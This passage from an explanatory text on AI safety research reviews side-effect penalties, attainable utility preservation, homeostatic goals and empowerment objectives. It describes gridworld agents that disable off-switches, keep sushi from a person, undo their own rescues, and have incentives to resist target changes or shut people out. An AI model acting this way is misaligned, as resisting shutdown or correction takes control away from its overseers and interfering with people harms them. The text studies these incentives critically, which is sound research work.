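The pump-room robot keeps the technician out because its reward favours steadiness. Some designers want steadiness as a safety measure, and use the penalties for change described earlier:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here *d* measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, explains why a penalty works better than a ban. A ban on breaking things would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette, while a penalty can allow that and still deter the robot from breaking a vase it could walk round. Suppose each breakage is penalized once, with *d* = 0.1, walking round the vase loses the robot 1 point, and making the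 omelette earns it 50. Any β between 10 and 500 then protects the vase and still allows the omelette.

People and natural processes also change the environment. If the penalty counts those changes against the agent, the agent can raise its score by *interference*, which means preventing or undoing them.

### Keeping sushi from a hungry person

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a gridworld based on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's moves, the belt carries a dish one square to the right, and a hungry person at the end eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. On the way, it can leave the sushi alone or take it off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so the reward favors neither.

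The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. For the measure of change, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, the average loss of access to possible states:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0).

Without discounting, the reachability R(y, x) is 1 if the agent can get from state y to state x and 0 if it can't.

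Suppose a simplified restaurant has 20 states, ten with the dish and ten without, and the robot can always put the dish back after taking it. At the start, the robot can reach all 20 states. Once the person has eaten the dish, the robot can never again reach the ten states that include it, so *d* is 0.5. If the robot takes the dish first, it can still reach all 20, so *d* is 0. The robot therefore scores better on every later step if it keeps the person from eating.

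The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer counts as a change. The table gives the penalty per step after the time of the meal, with β set to 1, and includes a version of the measure that counts gains in reachability as well as losses.

| Baseline | What counts as change | Person eats the sushi | Robot takes the sushi |
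|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Losses only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Starting state | Losses and gains | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inaction | Losses only | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | Losses and gains | 0 | 0.5 |

The inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere, but only the version that counts gains gives the robot a reason not to.

The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, they took the sushi off the belt, which gave them control of only a dish, but at a person's expense. They scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. With the inaction baseline, they scored close to 1. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8, so the starting-state penalty was worse than having none.

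A cruder measure, which counts only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, avoided interference by accident. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach, and taking the sushi can't bring the penalty below its maximum. But this also makes the measure poor at preventing damage, because the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In another gridworld, agents with this penalty pushed a box into a corner from which they could never retrieve it, although a slightly longer route would have avoided this.

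### Saving a vase and then breaking it

The inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own work when its task is to prevent something. In a second conveyor-belt gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so rescuing it makes the world differ from the baseline. A measure that counts gains as well as losses then penalizes the agent on every remaining step. At 0.5 points per step with 16 steps left, the agent would lose 8 points. It can avoid most of this loss by putting the vase back on the belt to break, and it keeps the 50 points.

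Krakovna and colleagues use the term *offsetting* for an agent undoing what it has just achieved, and many of their agents did it. A robot that puts out a fire could likewise have a reason to relight it.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline removes this reason by comparing each action with doing nothing on that step alone, from the state the agent has actually reached. The rescue then counts only once, because on the next step doing nothing would leave the vase safe, and putting it back would be a new change. The comparison also has to cover later steps, because a vase on the belt doesn't break at once. The penalty therefore compares two predicted futures, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing throughout.

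This baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car wouldn't count as a side effect. The baseline can also discourage an agent from undoing its own changes. If a robot opened a door to get through, closing it would count as a new change.

### Penalising gains in power

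*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures change by what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its task and defined its reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s*. The division makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

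Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and the agent could earn 4, 3 and 3 on them after doing nothing. Smashing a vase would change these to 4, 1 and 3. With λ at 0.67, the value in most of the experiments, the penalty would be 0.67 × 2/10, or about 0.13. Picking up a master key would raise the amounts to 6, 5 and 5, for a penalty of about 0.40. The agent would take the key only if doing so added more than 0.40 to its reward for the task.

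The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to avoid a side effect in a small gridworld, because an action that interferes with one goal tends to affect many others. POWER is also an average of attainable reward over many goals, so AUP comes close to penalizing both increases and decreases in the agent's own POWER.

Counting gains matters most for shutdown. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, but if it disables the switch, it can still pursue all of them. Disabling the switch therefore incurs a very large penalty if gains count, and none if only losses do.

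### Interference, offsetting and the off-switch

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of the penalty in small gridworlds. In the interference test, the agent could block a pallet moving towards a person. The offsetting test used the vase on the belt. In the off-switch test, the agent would be turned off within two steps, too soon to reach its goal, unless it disabled the switch. The best outcome was for it to leave the switch alone and fail at the task.

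| Penalty | Interference | Offsetting | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, learned without a model | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, inaction | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, starting state | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Relative reachability, inaction, losses only | Passed | Failed | Failed |

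The agent with no penalty neither interfered nor offset, so in these tests the penalty caused both faults. That agent did disable the off-switch, because the task reward alone gave it a reason to stay on. A designer therefore needs a penalty that outweighs the agent's task-based reason to resist shutdown without giving it a new reason to interfere.

The agents that passed all three tests planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld. The "learned without a model" agent used the same formula but compared only one step at a time. With a discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary goal of staying on is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 if the agent disables the switch now. If it does nothing, it could still disable the switch on the next step, so the goal is worth 249. The penalty therefore counts a change of only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

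Raising λ doesn't solve this problem. In the other gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and leaves a reward of 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task.

Krakovna and colleagues also ran an off-switch test, with partly different results. Their agents left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting-state baseline, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The starting-state AUP agent disabled it unless λ was above 1. At the start, this agent could pursue all its auxiliary goals, so being off was a larger departure from the starting state than staying on. The starting-state baseline can therefore favour or oppose shutdown, depending on the rest of the penalty.

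None of Krakovna and colleagues' versions of relative reachability or attainable utility reliably passed both the offsetting and off-switch tests with the inaction baseline. Versions that counted gains protected the off-switch but encouraged offsetting, while those that counted only losses could prevent offsetting but didn't protect the switch. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all their tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, but they didn't try this combination.

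AUP's success in the off-switch gridworld also depends on the fact that the agent is shut down if it does nothing. If a technician instead needed the robot to unlock a panel first, doing nothing would keep the robot on. AUP would then penalize unlocking the panel, because the shutdown that followed would end the robot's ability to pursue any of its auxiliary goals. So AUP can make an agent accept a shutdown that would happen anyway but still discourage it from helping with one. Turner and colleagues partly intend this, because they don't want agents to switch themselves off.

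These experiments are stronger evidence that a suitable penalty exists than that designers would find it. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one with the best combined score for safety and task performance. The agent never saw this score, but the researchers needed it to choose β, and designers working in an unfamiliar environment wouldn't have it.

### Larger environments

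The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is possible only in tiny worlds. Even a board of ten by ten cells, each alive or dead, has about 10³⁰ states. SafeLife is a much harder test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die by simple rules and a small disturbance can grow into chaos. Its levels are randomly generated, and an agent can do damage in many ways, with some of the damage appearing only later. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

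*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that AUP worked in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. An agent would have needed far too much experience to learn random goals there, so the researchers collected observations from random exploration, trained a network to compress each one into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that AUP needed little extra computation and did not reduce performance on the task.

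This is good evidence that the method isn't limited to toy gridworlds. But SafeLife measures damage to patterns of cells. It has no off-switch and no person whose plans the agent could block. Turner also says that the thesis offers no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to language-model agents. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers and adjusted the penalty's weight as the agent's mistakes became known.

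### Goals with a set point

Designers could also give an agent goals that it can finish. A *homeostatic objective* has a set point, and the reward falls when the measured quantity moves away from it in either direction. A simple version is

reward = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the weight of each target. If the only target is 100 paperclips and its weight is 1, going from 90 to 91 gains 19 points, going from 99 to 100 gains 1, and going from 100 to 101 loses 1. This has the same shape as the bell-curve reward for SMiRL's humanoid, except that the designer fixes the centre of the curve in advance.

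In the online essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that homeostatic agents would be safer than agents that maximise something without limit. An agent whose targets are all met can stay idle. If it has several targets, pushing one to an extreme takes effort away from the others, where it would gain more. Pihlakas also expects these agents to accept new targets fairly easily, since they have little to gain from planning far ahead.

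The main point seems right, because an agent trying to make 100 paperclips soon runs out of uses for more resources, while one trying to make as many as possible can always use more. This weakens the argument from instrumental convergence, which is most worrying when agents seek ever more power.

### Defending the set point

An agent may need little power to bring something to a target, but it can need more to keep it there if people keep disturbing it. Suppose a robot keeps a room at 20 degrees, and a person opens the window at random on half of all steps, which lowers the temperature to 18. If the robot loses points equal to the squared error, it loses 4 points half the time, or 2 per step on average. If it also loses 10 points for fastening the window shut, it makes up that loss after five steps and is 190 points better off after a hundred.

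A set point therefore limits how much an agent gains from control, but the agent may still gain enough to do harm. Once the window is shut, the robot gains nothing from further power over the room or the person. With a stronger heater, the robot might not have needed to shut the window. It would also have no reason to touch the window if any temperature from 17 to 23 degrees counted as perfect.

Rare disturbances are harder to deal with. A commenter on the essay imagined an AI that wants only to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It could build a fortress around the bin to make that number slightly more certain. Penalizing the squared error gives it more reason to do so. If the bin has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being empty on each step, the average penalty is 100²/10,000 = 1 per step, the same as if the bin were always one paperclip short.

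Making the AI averse to effort might not help. The commenter pointed out that such an AI could, with little effort, run a copy of itself without the aversion and let the copy build the fortress. Pihlakas replied that the original would be responsible for what its copy did, and that other objectives would count against devoting so much to walls. Whoever ordered the paperclips also probably wants to take them away. These are sensible considerations, but the formula with one target leaves them out, so designers would have to add them. Pihlakas agreed that homeostasis is not sufficient by itself.

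Changing the target raises a similar problem. Suppose someone wants to raise the room's target from 20 to 22 degrees. If the robot judges the future by its present target, it expects to lose 4 points per step after the change, so it has a reason to prevent the change. If it judges each moment by the target in force at that moment, it has no such reason, but it could gain by persuading people to set the target to the room's current temperature. The essay says that an agent should neither resist target changes nor cause them, and lists the details as an open problem.

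### Can agents hold a set point?

The argument for bounded targets also assumes that agents will learn to keep to them. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested this in gridworlds where an agent loses points for eating or drinking too much as well as too little. The learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, had only one trial and received descriptions of the grid and earlier rewards. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes.

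| Agent | Food without a limit | Food with a set point | Food and drink with set points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN, best of three versions | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but did no better than random actions when food had a set point. The handwritten rules show that the task was possible. Even in a fixed layout, the best of the trained agents scored only −73 with the food set point. The scores combine penalties for eating too much and too little, so we can't tell from them whether the agents were greedy or simply incompetent.

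*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid to make the task easier for language models. On each of 100 steps, GPT-4o-mini or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose how much to consume, and a random fluctuation then moved the level up or down. Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they often did well at first and then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o-mini managed both for about 40 steps, but by the end one was 227 above its target of 100. In another, it consumed more and more until it was nearly 11,000 above the target.

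This was a poor strategy for earning the homeostatic reward, since every extra unit lowered the score. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions or reverted to a habit of maximising, but their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The paper also presents selected runs without overall failure rates, and both models are now far behind the best available. The result is still a warning about the safety case for bounded goals, because a language model can understand a limit and later act as if it weren't there.

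Neither set of experiments tested whether an agent would defend a set point against people. The language model simulations included nobody the agent could keep out and nothing it could lock. The gridworlds tested whether an agent would share food with another agent, but not whether it would accept correction. Pihlakas plans further gridworlds in which some agents can change others' objectives and the others can obstruct the change.

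## Does rewarding an agent's own influence make it seek power?

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve things. Empowerment does nearly the reverse and rewards an agent for how much it could influence what it later senses. This reward alone gives the agent a reason to keep its options open. Whether it also gives the agent a reason to gain power over people depends on what the agent can sense and who obstructs it.

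### Counting what an agent could do

The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They defined it as a *channel capacity*, the engineers' term for the most information that a noisy line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message, and its later sensor readings are what arrives at the other end. For an agent in state *s* that looks *n* steps ahead,

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

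where A is a sequence of *n* actions, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and the maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that this is potential influence. The agent works out what it could do from a state, but it doesn't have to do it.

If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. The table gives empowerment in bits for the robot in the nine-cell room, assuming it senses only its own position.

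| Where the robot is | One move | Two moves | Four moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 1.58 | 2.58 | 3.17 |
| Locked in a one-cell cupboard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the corner, two of the four moves hit a wall, so one move has three possible outcomes and log₂ 3 is 1.58. (The earlier figure of 1.5 bits assumed that the robot makes all four moves equally often. It gets 1.58 by hitting a wall only a third of the time.)

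The robot's incentives depend heavily on its horizon, the number of moves it looks ahead. With a horizon of one or two moves, it prefers the centre to the corner. In four moves it can reach all nine cells from anywhere, so it has no reason to prefer one cell to another, and if the door is locked, looking further ahead adds nothing. But if the door is open and leads to a building with a thousand such rooms, a robot that looks far enough ahead has log₂ 9,000, or about 13.1, bits of influence. It therefore has a strong reason to stop anyone from locking the door, while a robot in the far corner that looks only one move ahead has no such reason.

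Noise sharply reduces empowerment. Suppose that half the time the robot's move fails and it slides into a neighbouring cell at random. From the centre, it reaches the intended cell with probability 0.625, including the times it slides there by chance, and its one-move empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.45. The calculation is the same if the slides are caused by a person nudging the robot. Salge and colleagues cite earlier work in which unpredictable agents acted as noise and lowered the empowerment of an agent that interacted with them. So the robot has a reason to avoid people who jostle it, or to keep them out.

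But a person who only moves a ball around doesn't lower this robot's score, provided that the ball doesn't block the robot or hide the results of its moves. The same ball may lower a surprise minimiser's score by 2 bits per step. Empowerment is also never negative, so an empowerment maximiser can't improve its score by being switched off, as some surprise minimisers can. It therefore has less reason than they do to stop harmless changes, and more reason to resist anyone who would block it, confine it or turn it off.

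An agent's influence counts toward its empowerment only as far as the agent can observe it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but can't sense the box's location, so it can't perceive that it is pushing anything. A robot that senses only its own position gains no empowerment directly from being able to give people orders, while one that can see what people do might gain a lot.

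### Guessing the action from the outcome

Exact empowerment soon becomes too expensive to calculate. The agents in Salge and colleagues' experiments have 12 actions per turn, which gives about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions. The researchers sampled 1,000 sequences at random and counted the different endings, but this works only where actions have certain outcomes. Belikov explains a method that also copes with noise. It relies on the fact that mutual information is the same in both directions:

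I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

The left-hand side measures how much the action tells us about the outcome, and the right-hand side how much the outcome tells us about the action. The agent trains an *inverse model*, a network *q* that sees the states before and after a move and guesses which action came between them. The reward for taking action *a* is then

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s),

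where π is the agent's policy. If the robot in the centre makes all four moves equally often, its new position shows for certain which move it made, and the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. In the corner, staying put could result from either of two moves, so hitting a wall earns 1 bit and any other move earns 2, for an average of 1.5. On a floor so slippery that the moves make no difference, the best guess is ¼ and the reward is zero.

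An inverse model is usually easier to learn than a model that predicts the next state, because the robot has only four moves but might see millions of different camera images. The average reward can't exceed the true mutual information, which can't exceed empowerment, so an inverse model that guesses poorly makes an agent underestimate its influence.

This method also changes the reward to *effective empowerment*, the information that the agent's actions carry under the policy it actually follows. A robot that always makes the same move from a given cell earns nothing, because its move is known before the outcome, so it has to act unpredictably to earn the reward. Belikov gives the example of a robot that might learn to fill a notebook with random symbols. If actions can take a continuous range of values, an agent can also raise its reward just by making larger movements, so designers have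 to limit the range.

Scoring one action at a time can miss influence altogether. Suppose a lamp comes on only if a robot's two button presses differ, and the robot sees nothing after the first press. If it presses at random and doesn't remember what it did, neither press alone carries any information about the lamp, even though the two together determine whether it comes on and so carry 1 bit of information about it.

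### Empowerment compared with POWER

Turner and colleagues define POWER by how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals, whereas empowerment doesn't depend on goals. The two measures often agree, but they can rank states in opposite orders. Suppose a robot is in a hall with doors to four small rooms, all of which lead on to the same dead end. Another hall has doors to two rooms, and the robot can stay in either of them. With a one-step horizon, the first hall has 2 bits of empowerment and the second has 1. But with random rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first hall has a POWER of 0.53 and the second 0.67. The first hall's POWER is lower because the robot will end up in the dead end whichever door it chooses.

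A longer horizon would correct this ranking, but Turner and colleagues describe pairs of states with equal empowerment at every horizon. For example, from one starting point a robot chooses between two stops, each leading to a different final room. From another, it also chooses between two stops, but it can reach either final room from either stop. In both cases the robot has two possible locations after each step, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But the second starting point lets it choose the stop and the final room separately, which gives it a POWER of 0.67 with a discount factor of 0.5, against 0.62 for the first. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring influence over the agent's whole route might solve the problem. In this example, that measure would be 1 bit for the first starting point, which has two possible routes, and 2 bits for the second, which has four.

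The measures also differ in how much they favour very large amounts of power. With the same random rewards, an agent that already has ten or so options gains very little POWER from having more, but its empowerment keeps growing. Going from nine outcomes to 9,000 raises empowerment from 3.2 bits to 13.1. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore always has a reason to expand, although each further bit requires doubling the number of outcomes.

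These extra outcomes may not be worth anything. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two sets of controls for a person who has one of four possible goals and three time steps to reach it. The first is a board of seven switches that have no effect on any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none on each step, which gives eight choices, or 3 bits of empowerment, per step and 9 bits in total. The second lets the person reach any of the four goals but gives only 3.7 bits. In simulations of 1,000 small random environments, empowerment and a score based on goal attainment ranked states somewhat similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. An agent that maximises empowerment might therefore waste its time collecting useless switches, which would pose little threat.

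### Staircases, bridges and dams

Salge and colleagues tested empowerment in a world of blocks modelled on the computer game *Minecraft*. On each turn, the agent estimated how many places it could reach in the 15 steps after each possible action, and took the action with the highest estimate. It could pick up, place and destroy blocks, and it had a perfect model of the world.

Agents with three kinds of body pursued the same objective for 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, cleared them out of the middle of its world. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got back out of a hole. Its estimated empowerment was high partly because it had the option of digging down, even though doing so would have trapped it.

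Each of the two active builders made a world that suited its own body. The researchers calculated that a flying agent in the climber's place would usually have had less empowerment than the climber did. The flyer's world also suited the climber badly. No other agents were present, but the result suggests how an agent could reduce other agents' influence without having any goal that concerned them.

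Other worlds contained lava, which killed any agent next to it. The reward had no term for death, but death reduces empowerment to zero. When a stream of lava divided the world, the agent usually carried a block to it, built a bridge and crossed. When lava was spreading, agents built small islands, dug sealed caves or stopped the flow with dams and trenches. None died in about 50 trials.

These agents protected themselves and gained control over objects and their own options, and they built bridges and dams without being programmed to. They ignored the lava until it began to cut off places they could have reached. An agent like this would probably treat a planned shutdown the same way. It would have no reason to react until the shutdown came within its horizon, and then it would have a strong reason to prevent it. Salge and colleagues didn't test this, and their small worlds had no off-switch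 or people.

### Influence that an agent doesn't use

Agents with the same objective did much less in Rhinehart and colleagues' two-room world and stopped no particles. They had to estimate their empowerment from images that showed only part of their surroundings. They looked at the moving particles somewhat more often than a random policy did, but didn't try to control them. Rhinehart and colleagues explain that empowerment concerns how far an agent could control its future observations, whereas their own objective concerns the underlying state of the world.

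The definition suggests two further reasons. First, a moving particle usually doesn't interfere with the agent's own movements, so it does little to reduce the agent's empowerment. Second, an agent in this world can stop a particle only once, and afterwards it has no influence over that particle. Empowerment rewards the agent for being able to choose whether to stop the particle, so stopping it may lower the reward. The evidence is limited because the researchers tried only one method of estimating empowerment.

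To keep the agent from getting stuck flipping a switch, Belikov proposes giving it a battery and making its movements less reliable when the charge is low. The agent would then have to leave the switch to recharge. This would also give it a reason to secure a supply of energy, one of the convergent means that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Belikov hasn't yet tested such an environment.

### When one agent's influence costs another

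If several agents share a world, each can affect how much influence the others have. Salge and colleagues summarise work by Philippe Capdepuy in which, in some situations, an agent could raise its empowerment only by lowering another's, while in others selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, show why agents can come into conflict. They treat an agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as noise. For a single measured quantity, the agent's empowerment is then

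½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power).

If the signal has a power of 3 and the agent's sensor adds noise of 1, the agent has 1 bit of influence. If a neighbour's actions add 2 more units of noise, the agent's influence falls to half a bit. The agent can therefore gain by reducing its neighbour's effect on it.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent turned one pendulum and was rewarded for its influence over that pendulum's angle, called empowerment. When one agent was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum back. When the agents were similarly strong, both pendulums could stand upright together, though each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant one. The stronger agent restrained the weaker one as a side effect of getting into a good position for itself,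 since its reward covered only its own pendulum.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that turn by default towards their neighbours' heading. With only this behaviour, all the agents ended up travelling the same way and lost most of their individual control. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. The agents resisted the group's influence, but none gained power over the rest. In a flock of 100 where all the others maximised one leader's empowerment, the leader gained influence and the others gave up their freedom to choose a direction. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines a similar trade-off for AI assistants, which can raise one person's influence at a bystander's expense.

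Designers can also make an agent hostile on purpose. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes computer-game opponents that maximise their own empowerment and minimise another agent's. The paper also defines *transfer empowerment*, the potential influence of one agent's actions on what another agent senses. This is closer to power over others than ordinary empowerment is.

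Ordinary empowerment can still give an agent a reason to want obedient people. Belikov considers two agents that exchange messages. If one gives a different, predictable reply to each message, the other gains influence over what it will hear next. With eight possible messages, it gains 3 bits, but if the replies are random, it gains nothing. If a person were giving the replies, the agent would do better the more reliably that person responded to it. This influence might be trivial, since the messages needn't mean anything, but the agent would get the same reward if the person were carrying out instructions, provided that it could see the response. None of these experiments included a person, so whether trained agents would exploit people in this way remains unknown.

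### Does AIXI maximise empowerment?

All the agents discussed so far had empowerment in their reward. But Hayashi and Takahashi claim that an ideal agent maximises a form of empowerment whatever reward it is trained on. If they are right, agents seek power out of curiosity as well as to gain reward, and designers can't prevent this by leaving empowerment out of the reward.

Their argument is about AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal agent discussed earlier, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own actions. In their formulation, Self-AIXI chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

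Q(h, a) − λ ln [π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h)].

Here *h* is the history so far, Q is the estimated future reward, π* is the optimal policy, and λ is a weight. The mixture policy ζ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. It averages many candidate policies, weighted by how well each has predicted the agent's actions. Averaging the logarithm over the actions π* would take gives the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(π* ‖ ζ), which measures how badly ζ predicts those actions. The divergence is zero when the two policies match.

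Hayashi and Takahashi then write empowerment as the largest possible average of

ln [p(z | h′) / p(z | h)],

where *z* is a sequence of actions and *h′* is the later history. The top of the fraction is how likely the actions look in hindsight, and the bottom is how likely they looked beforehand. *Variational empowerment* replaces the hindsight probability with an approximation *q*, much as an inverse model does. It equals empowerment minus the error in the approximation.

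The key step is to use the optimal policy π* for the hindsight probability and the mixture policy ζ for its approximation. The error then becomes the divergence between the two policies, added up over the steps:

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ).

As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent has maximised variational empowerment, and that AIXI maximises empowerment too, since Self-AIXI comes to match it. They also find the same expression, with its sign reversed, in a formula for free energy, and use this to link the result to active inference and the drive to reduce uncertainty.

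The divergence can fall even as the agent's influence shrinks. Suppose the robot gets a reward only inside the one-cell cupboard, and the door locks behind it permanently. At first it is in the centre of the room and gives the best move a probability of ½, so the divergence is 1 bit. Once it has learned to go into the cupboard and stay there, the divergence is zero, which is the paper's sign that the agent is maximising empowerment. But its actual one-move empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to zero. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI would similarly seek its own death if its rewards were always negative.

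The substitution fails because both policies give the probability of an action before its result is known. The divergence therefore compares two predictions of what the agent will do, and it can be the same whether the action moves the robot across the room or has no effect. When the divergence falls to zero, the agent's approximation has become accurate, but the influence it was supposed to approximate may not have grown.

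The other term in the equation, empowerment itself, doesn't support the argument either. The paper defines a history as including the agent's own actions. Taken literally, the later history always reveals what the agent did, so a robot moving at random in the cupboard would score 2 bits per move without influencing anything. In one place the paper instead describes *h′* as the resulting state. The term is then ordinary empowerment, but the argument gives no reason to think the agent increases it.

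An optimal agent generally doesn't have much effective empowerment either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if an agent never acts at random, then once we know its goal, its actions add no information to the course of events. They conclude that maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal are "opposite activities", because maximising the information needs randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to avoid. AIXI has a single reward and always takes an action that it expects to be best, so it is clearly pursuing a goal rather than maximising this information.

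The term that Hayashi and Takahashi rename isn't essential to the agent either. If λ is zero, the rule reduces to the original Self-AIXI, which already comes to match AIXI's performance under their assumptions. If λ is positive, as in the main text, the term counts against actions that the optimal policy favours more strongly than ζ does, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. (The appendix at one point makes λ negative, which would reverse this.)

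The paper contains no experiments, and Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual. Their later paper on energy efficiency, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026), defines empowerment in the standard way, as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors. Under that definition, an agent's empowerment does not change when it learns a better policy for the same situation.

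Curiosity could still lead an agent to seek power. Hayashi and Takahashi give the example of an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. It would learn more if it had more instruments, more places to investigate and more time before anyone switched it off. This worry is reasonable, but it is the usual instrumental convergence argument with knowledge as the goal, and it doesn't depend on AIXI maximising empowerment.

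## Is it safer to reward an AI for people's influence instead of its own?

A robot with an empowerment reward has a reason to keep its own options open. If the reward instead measures a person's influence, the robot has a reason to keep that person's options open. The hope is that pursuing control will then benefit the person, even if the robot doesn't know what the person wants. But people don't always want as many options as possible, and giving one person more influence can harm others.

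### Opening doors without knowing where people are going

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a robot that operates four doors. A person is heading for door C, but a robot that tries to guess this from the person's movements wrongly opens door B. A robot rewarded for the person's empowerment opens both. It leaves the other two shut, because the person can't fit through one of them and the other leads to the same place as C. The reward is

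R = R_general + c × E(person),

where R_general covers anything unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, E is the estimated empowerment of the person, and c is a weight.

The researchers tested the idea in a gridworld where heavy blocks, which only the assistant could move, trapped a simulated person. Some assistants kept a list of possible goals and updated the probability of each one as the person moved. The table shows the results of 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on every side. The step counts leave out failed trials.

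| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Considers two goals, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Considers two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Considers every cell | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal failed when they put a block on top of the real one. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and neither of them did anything useful again. An empowerment assistant would move that block because it was in the person's way. The empowerment assistant was slower, but it was much more reliable than an assistant with the wrong list of goals.

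### The copilot that wouldn't land

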